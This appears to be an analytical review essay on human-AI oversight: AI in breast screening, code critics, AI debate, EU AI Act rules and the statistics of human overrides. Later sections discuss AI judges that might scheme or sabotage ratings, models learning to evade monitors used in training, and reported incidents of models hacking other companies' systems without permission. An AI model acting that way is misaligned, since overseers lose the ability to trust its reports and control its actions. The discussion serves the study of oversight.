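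The count of 204 cancers overstates what the alerts added, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same share of women.

The result depends heavily on that adjustment, because the rates before it were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI software, and they used it more often for examinations that it had tagged as normal. The AI group therefore contained more women who were unlikely to have cancer, which made the unadjusted difference too small. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can't rule out other differences between the groups as a randomized trial would.

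The "normal" tags may also have affected how carefully radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Easy images take less time, so the difference doesn't prove that the tags made anyone careless, but it does make the radiologists' agreement with a "normal" tag weaker evidence than a reading by someone who hadn't seen the tag.

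The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept the radiologists' and the AI's readings fully separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). One radiologist and the AI therefore found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone. The review warns against averaging this study with the Swedish randomized trial, because they tested different workflows.

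### When people can overrule the AI

Separate readings create useful disagreements, but the people who settle them can undo the benefit. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) examined this using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two British screening centers. They compared the original pair of human readers with the first of those readers paired with an AI from Google. Two further readers arbitrated where a center's rules required it. These arbitrators saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's verdict and the areas it had highlighted, according to Xi and Golden (2026) in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

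| | Two humans | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by either reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers flagged after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women flagged by either reader | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women flagged after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The detection rates look low because the researchers also counted cancers that doctors found later, up to and including the next screening round about three years on. The human and the AI flagged almost ten percentage points more of these cancers than two humans did before arbitration, but the difference was about one point afterward.

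Arbitration still worked mostly as intended. Based on the published rates, it removed about 3,900 false alarms from the human-AI pair, along with about 117 correct alarms. Without it, the pair would have followed the "either may flag" rule and called back more than a tenth of all healthy women.

The AI had correctly flagged 93 of the cancers that arbitrators dismissed, including 80 that the original screening had missed. The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still overruled it.

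One possible remedy is to give the AI's strongest alarms more weight than an ordinary opinion. The Swedish randomized trial did something like this by telling radiologists to call back the 1% of people the AI rated riskiest, unless the alarm was obviously false. Nobody has tested whether that rule explains the trial's better results.

The British arrangement saves work even though it detects few additional cancers. Human readings fell by 46%, after accounting for examinations that the AI couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and each takes longer than a reading. Xi and Golden, who work at Google, estimate that readers would still save 36% to 44% of their time.

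A second reader can also be less accurate after an AI than after another radiologist. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after a first reading by either another radiologist or an AI. Final accuracy was 85.0% after a radiologist and 80.8% after the AI. The AI's own accuracy was 74.0%, so the second reader corrected many of its errors. But the AI and a radiologist together were still less accurate than the radiologists who read first, who averaged 84.5%. The AI was unusually weak in this study, so the result mainly shows that putting a poor judge first reduces accuracy.

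### An AI that criticizes

An AI can point out possible errors for a person to check instead of giving a verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to write critiques of code, which produced the CriticGPT system mentioned at the start. The models caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

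The AI critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The team was therefore better than the AI alone if false reports waste time or lead people to break working code.

Suppose a critic reports 100 real bugs and 60 false ones. A reviewer rejects 40 of the false reports and 5 of the real ones, but finds 5 bugs that the critic missed. The team still reports 100 real bugs, but only 20 false ones. A stricter critic could also report fewer false bugs, but it would usually miss more real ones.

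A critique is easier to check than a verdict because, like the evidence-only assistance in the fact-checking study, it gives the reviewer something specific to verify, such as a claim that a line of code divides by zero. But if the critic doesn't mention a bug, the reviewer may assume there is none, which is the same omission that Skitka and colleagues observed in simulated cockpits.

A reviewer can reduce this risk by examining the code before reading the critique. The German alert system works in this order, though its AI criticizes a human's verdict rather than another AI's work. Radiologists rejected about half of its alerts. Working in this order requires a full human review first, so the AI saves much less time than it might have.

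### Two AIs that argue before a human

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides which is right. The judge hears a case for each answer and so has no single verdict to copy. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't answer a question alone could still recognize the better argument.

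Whether debate helps a judge has depended on what the debaters know. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Short debates about long stories also failed to help.

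Many of these experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, so a person who always followed its advice would do no better than chance. A real AI adviser argues for the answer it rates most likely, which makes it much harder to beat. *Confirmation bias* reports no gain in accuracy over this kind of open advice in its two studies. It also reports no known published test in which any such protocol had beaten an up-to-date model that openly gave human judges its own answer.

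Debate may be most useful when people start with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues tested this on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the 507 human participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate or a consultation, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments.

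| What people read or did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The last three groups all read a debate before answering again. Their pooled accuracy, calculated from the counts that the percentages imply, rose from about 48% before the debate to 59% after it, a gain of ten points.

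Discussion with other participants did not improve accuracy further, as people were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after. Combining people's separate answers by vote worked better. The vote's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. As the jury theorems suggest, voting helps most when people form their judgments separately.

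People's confidence after the debate also helped indicate whether they were right. In the sample used for this analysis, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those people rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence. A team could therefore accept the confident answers and examine the rest more closely.

These gains are augmentation, meaning improvements over unaided people. Without instructions to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time on the same material before seeing any debate. The comparison puts the human participants at a disadvantage, because the researchers made sure that about half of them started with a false belief. Still, a team would have gotten more accurate answers to these questions by asking either model.

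Debaters, like Dietrich and List's jurors, can also be limited by the evidence they share. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither can point out a fact the model lacks or a mistake it always makes, so the judge hears two opposing arguments built on the same faulty evidence. Debate gives the judge more to read than a single AI's answer does, which makes it a time-consuming way to check routine work.

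### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as software that matches a face on camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

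These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, took effect on July 27, 2026 and delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote identification, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

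Two separate checks protect people from a wrong match only to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. A close look-alike may fool both, just as other judges who never confer err on the same difficult items. Both checkers also start from the same AI suggestion, which may push them toward the same answer.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects to the whole approach. He argues that such rules assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors, but the great majority of the evidence suggests they cannot. He adds that the rules do harm by creating a false sense of security. A government may adopt a flawed system because a human will check it, and the vendor and the policymakers then face less blame when it fails.

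Later evidence supports part of his argument. Claude Code's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In the fact-checking study, warning people that the AI could be misleading did not protect them from its wrong verdicts.

A defender of these rules can reply that how well people oversee AI depends on the task and the procedure. When the endoscopists in the colorectal study overruled the AI, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong, and the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with radiologists making every final decision. Article 14 also places duties on the companies that design the systems, rather than just telling a person to monitor them. And a human decision-maker can hear someone's case and answer for the result, which has value even if it doesn't reduce errors.

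This reply works best against the claim that oversight always fails. It doesn't answer Green's concern about false security, because a system can have an override button, a trained operator and a warning about automation bias while its overseer still misses most of its mistakes. To check whether oversight is working, a regulator would need to know how often overseers stop the system's wrong outputs and how often they reject its correct ones.

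## Does a less accurate human still help a more accurate AI?

A human can correct an AI only where the AI is wrong, so the gain in accuracy can't exceed the AI's error rate. Even a perfect human can add at most ten percentage points to an AI that is right 90% of the time, and at most two to one that is right 98% of the time. The table pairs AIs of increasing accuracy with a human who is right 80% of the time and errs independently.

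| AI accuracy | Opportunity (only the human right) | Risk (only the AI right) | How often the human is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| 98% | 1.6% | 19.6% | 7.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 19.98% | 0.4% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99.9%, the share of items on which the human and the AI disagree falls only from 26% to 20%. The human still objects nearly as often, but almost all of the objections are now mistaken.

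One real dataset comes close to the 98% row. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* collected answers to SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. On the 180 test questions, GPT-5-mini made three mistakes and the human majority made 33. Even if the human majority answered all three of the model's mistakes correctly, it was right on only 3 of the 36 questions where exactly one of the two was right. The researchers left this dataset out of their routing experiments.

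Weaker models left more room for humans to improve on their results. In 2022, Anthropic reported that people who chatted with an unreliable language model substantially outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided efforts. Four years later, the best routing rule in the multi-domain study gained 0.4 points over the AI. The tasks and methods differ too much for these results to establish a trend.

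### When should the human's objection win?

If all errors are equally bad, overruling the AI in a disagreement is worthwhile only when the human is more likely to be right than wrong, given everything the team knows about the disagreement.

When an AI is right 98% of the time and a human 80%, then out of 1,000 items, both are right on 784, only the AI on 196, only the human on 16, and neither on 4. If the human decided all 212 disagreements, the team would correct 16 of the AI's errors but introduce 196 new ones, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 80%. To beat the AI, the team would have to be more than 12.25 times as likely to side with the human when the human is right as when the human is wrong. With a 90% accurate AI, that threshold was 2.25.

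The rule applies to each override, so a human with low average accuracy can still help by choosing objections well. If the human insists on only five of the 212 objections and is right about three of those five, the team's accuracy rises to 98.1%. Peng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which one judge decides and the other steps in only when certain.

Specialists can sometimes be certain that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama consider problems that span several fields, where no single expert can check the whole answer. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart disease. Yin and colleagues call a statement that a given option is incorrect a complementary label.

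Such labels can even measure the AI's accuracy. Suppose each question has five possible answers, and a specialist correctly rules out one of the four wrong ones, picked at random. When the AI is wrong, there is a one in four chance that the specialist rules out its answer. If the specialist rules out the AI's answer on 3% of questions, the AI is wrong on about 12%. The specialist would score low on a test that required the full answer, and that score would not reflect their ability to rule out wrong ones.

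If errors differ in seriousness, the threshold for p moves. Let M be the harm of a missed danger and F the harm of a false alarm. When the human wants to stop an action that the AI would allow, being right avoids M and being wrong causes F. Stopping the action therefore pays if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

When the human wants to allow an action that the AI would block, the harms swap places and the threshold becomes M / (F + M). If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the human needs to be right only 9% of the time to justify stopping an action, but 91% of the time to justify allowing one. So it can make sense to let the same person stop an AI agent but not allow an action that the AI has blocked.

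How often the human's alarms are right also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on dangerous and safe actions. If half of all actions are dangerous, 7.5% of the alarms that only the human raises are right, so acting on them is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, fewer than one in a thousand of these alarms are right, and a missed danger would have to be about 1,200 times as bad.

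### Disagreement as a reason to look again

A team could send the 212 disagreements to a slower and more reliable check, such as running the code or asking a panel of experts, instead of choosing between the two verdicts. Those disagreements contain 16 of the AI's 20 errors, while the same number of randomly chosen items would contain only about four.

The AI is right in 92.5% of these disagreements, so the check helps only if it is right more often than that. A check that is right 90% of the time would lower the team's accuracy to 97.5%. At 99%, it would raise the team's accuracy to 99.4% and remove more than two thirds of the AI's errors. That level of reliability is hard to reach in practice. In the British breast-screening study described earlier, arbitration dismissed most of the false alarms but also most of the extra cancers the AI had found.

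The benefit also depends on the human's independence. The table assumes a check that is right on 99% of the items it receives.

| Who judges alongside the AI | Disagreements per 1,000 items | AI errors among them | Accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at 80%, independent errors | 212 | 16 of 20 | 99.4% |
| Same human, copying the AI half the time | 106 | 8 of 20 | 98.7% |
| Same human, always copying the AI | 0 | 0 of 20 | 98.0% |
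| Human at 80%, errors correlated (phi = 0.2) | 190 | about 5 of 20 | 98.3% |
| Second AI at 98%, errors correlated (phi = 0.56) | 17 | about 9 of 20 | 98.9% |

A human who always copies the AI catches none of its errors. Even if the human doesn't copy, a modest correlation between their errors and the AI's removes most of the benefit, because an AI this accurate makes few errors, and those may be ones that people make too.

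The last row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models, which were somewhat less accurate than 98%. If the correlation also holds at 98% accuracy, a second AI finds fewer errors than an independent human but more than a human whose errors are slightly correlated with the AI's, and it sends far fewer items to the check. A team should therefore compare the human with a second AI before paying people to read everything. Both AIs make the remaining 11 errors, so only a different kind of judge could reveal them.

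Human readings are a large part of the cost. In the multi-domain study, people answered 18 questions in about 53 minutes and earned £15 an hour, or about 74p per answer, so having one person judge 1,000 items costs about £740. If a perfectly reliable check cost £10 per item, the 212 checks would bring the total to about £2,860, or £179 for each of the 16 corrected errors. That is cheap for correcting an unsafe medical decision but expensive for correcting a wrong date in a chatbot's answer.

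The AI's own uncertainty can serve as a trigger that takes less human work. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the 14.6% of sentences that the AI was unsure about contained about 47% of its errors, and identifying those sentences took no human work. On the deception tasks in the later study, however, the AI's confidence did not predict its errors.

Disagreement with a human is useful only if people contradict wrong AI verdicts more often than right ones. In the example, they do so four times as often. On the sentences that the fact-checking AI was unsure about, unassisted people contradicted 61.5% of its wrong verdicts and 28.7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2. On the SHADE-Arena transcripts of AI agents that might be pursuing a hidden goal, the published accuracy figures imply that the human majority contradicted 14 of the model's 27 wrong verdicts and 24 of its 37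 right ones, a ratio of 0.8. Disagreement was therefore, if anything, a sign that the AI was right. With so few transcripts, this could be chance, but it gives no reason to treat these people's objections as a sign that the AI is wrong.

### Reasons to keep the human

Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to build a hybrid human-AI judge. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes the plan as a response to technology companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura's arguments for keeping people involved largely match those in Jain's fact-checking paper, so they are not independent support.

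One argument for keeping the human is that AI judges may share blind spots with the systems they check. Sampura describes oversight by trusted humans as an uncorrelated layer of defense. The data support only the weaker claim that human and AI errors overlap less than the errors of two AI models do.

Shared blind spots matter more when a model is trained on the judges' approval. Average accuracy measures how well a judge does on a typical sample of items, but a model in training is rewarded for whatever the judge approves, so it can find the judge's mistakes and repeat them. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to cheat on a task, and the AI judge would miss 20 of them and the human 200, independently. If both must approve the model's work, only about four would still succeed. The human misses ten times as many as the AI judge but still catches about 16 of the 20 that the AI judge misses.

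Along these lines, Jain has argued that a model is less likely to learn to evade oversight if people take part from the beginning. The fact-checking study didn't test this prediction, because it didn't train a model against the hybrid judge. A model also needs only one of the four remaining loopholes to evade oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy and lists Jain among its core contributors. It warns that using a monitor as a training signal could teach an AI to hide bad behavior rather than stop it. A human monitor could have the same effect.

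People may also catch errors that the AI makes with full confidence, as human committees did with some of Sonnet's errors on unsafe household tasks. Routing by confidence would never send these errors to a person, so someone has to check items the AI is sure about, perhaps only those where a mistake would be most serious.

On questions of value, human judgment is part of the standard for a correct answer. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI in cases that depend on human preferences. They add that values change, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

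This argument is conceptual, so no accuracy score could refute it, but it doesn't show that any particular reviewer is right. A reviewer who guesses which of two replies another user preferred can be wrong, and an AI that has seen more of that user's choices may guess better. People are also inconsistent, and their answers can change with the wording of a question. A good enough AI might predict what a committee would decide without the committee having to meet. Someone would still have to compare those predictions with real people's decisions, but only on a sample of cases. The argument therefore supports having people set the standard and test the AI against it more than having them review every item.

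The last argument concerns trust. Jain and colleagues expect that more capable AI systems might learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. They acknowledge that people can do this too, but point out that institutions have long experience guarding against it. If an AI judge might deliberately approve certain harmful actions, a score of 98% on ordinary test items is weak evidence of how it would rate those actions.

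OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked into other companies' systems without permission. These incidents show that models can act outside their instructions, but not that an AI judge has sabotaged its ratings. A human reviewer might not notice such sabotage. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny.

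### Reasons to let the AI judge alone

Adding a weaker human often makes the result worse, which is the most direct objection to pairing. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams scored below the AI alone on average when the AI was the stronger member. Fortune (2025) reported on an advertising study that seemed to challenge the common belief that "centaur" teams of people and AI always beat either one alone. Even in the fact-checking study, AI-assisted people who judged every sentence never became more accurate than the AI. The gain came only from limiting people to the sentences the AI was unsure about.

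These results depend on who the humans were. The oversight studies used online workers, and the multi-domain study notes that experts might do much better, especially on graduate-level science. Practice also helps, although experienced fact-checkers were still individually less accurate than the AI.

Nobody knows how long people will be able to improve AI's judgments. Sampura expects human strengths to complement those of AI for many years, though its founders accept that AI may be the best judge of AI. They plan a public leaderboard that compares hybrid judges with AI-only and human ones. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, doubts that general benchmarks can settle such questions and wants tests for specific uses. Results in the existing studies vary widely between tasks, which supports her point.

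Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability. They expect oversight to become harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens, particularly when systems work at machine speed and scale, so their plan for very capable systems doesn't rely on human overseers alone. Human speed is already a practical limit, because a person who needs three minutes per item can judge about 160 in an eight-hour day.

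Jain and colleagues accept much of this. They write that AI is on course, by default, to consistently outperform human-AI teams, and that without complementarity there would be little reason to keep people in most decisions. They also call complementarity a requirement for effective human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But the Article's duties concern people's control over a system rather than the pair's accuracy. A person who can shut down a malfunctioning system may be worth having even if their verdicts on individual items never improve accuracy.

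A human who adds nothing can also create the false sense of security that Green warned about. BCG, a consulting firm, describes a 2023 credit-scoring case at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court found that lending decisions supposedly made by people were effectively automated, because those people routinely relied on an algorithm's score alone.

This can happen even when nobody is careless. A team with only the two verdicts to go on usually does best by following the AI every time, like the pair of voters described earlier. A reviewer who signs off on decisions under that rule takes the blame for errors without being able to prevent any. A team can count the decisions a reviewer changed to see whether the reviewer has any influence, and then check how many of those changes were right.
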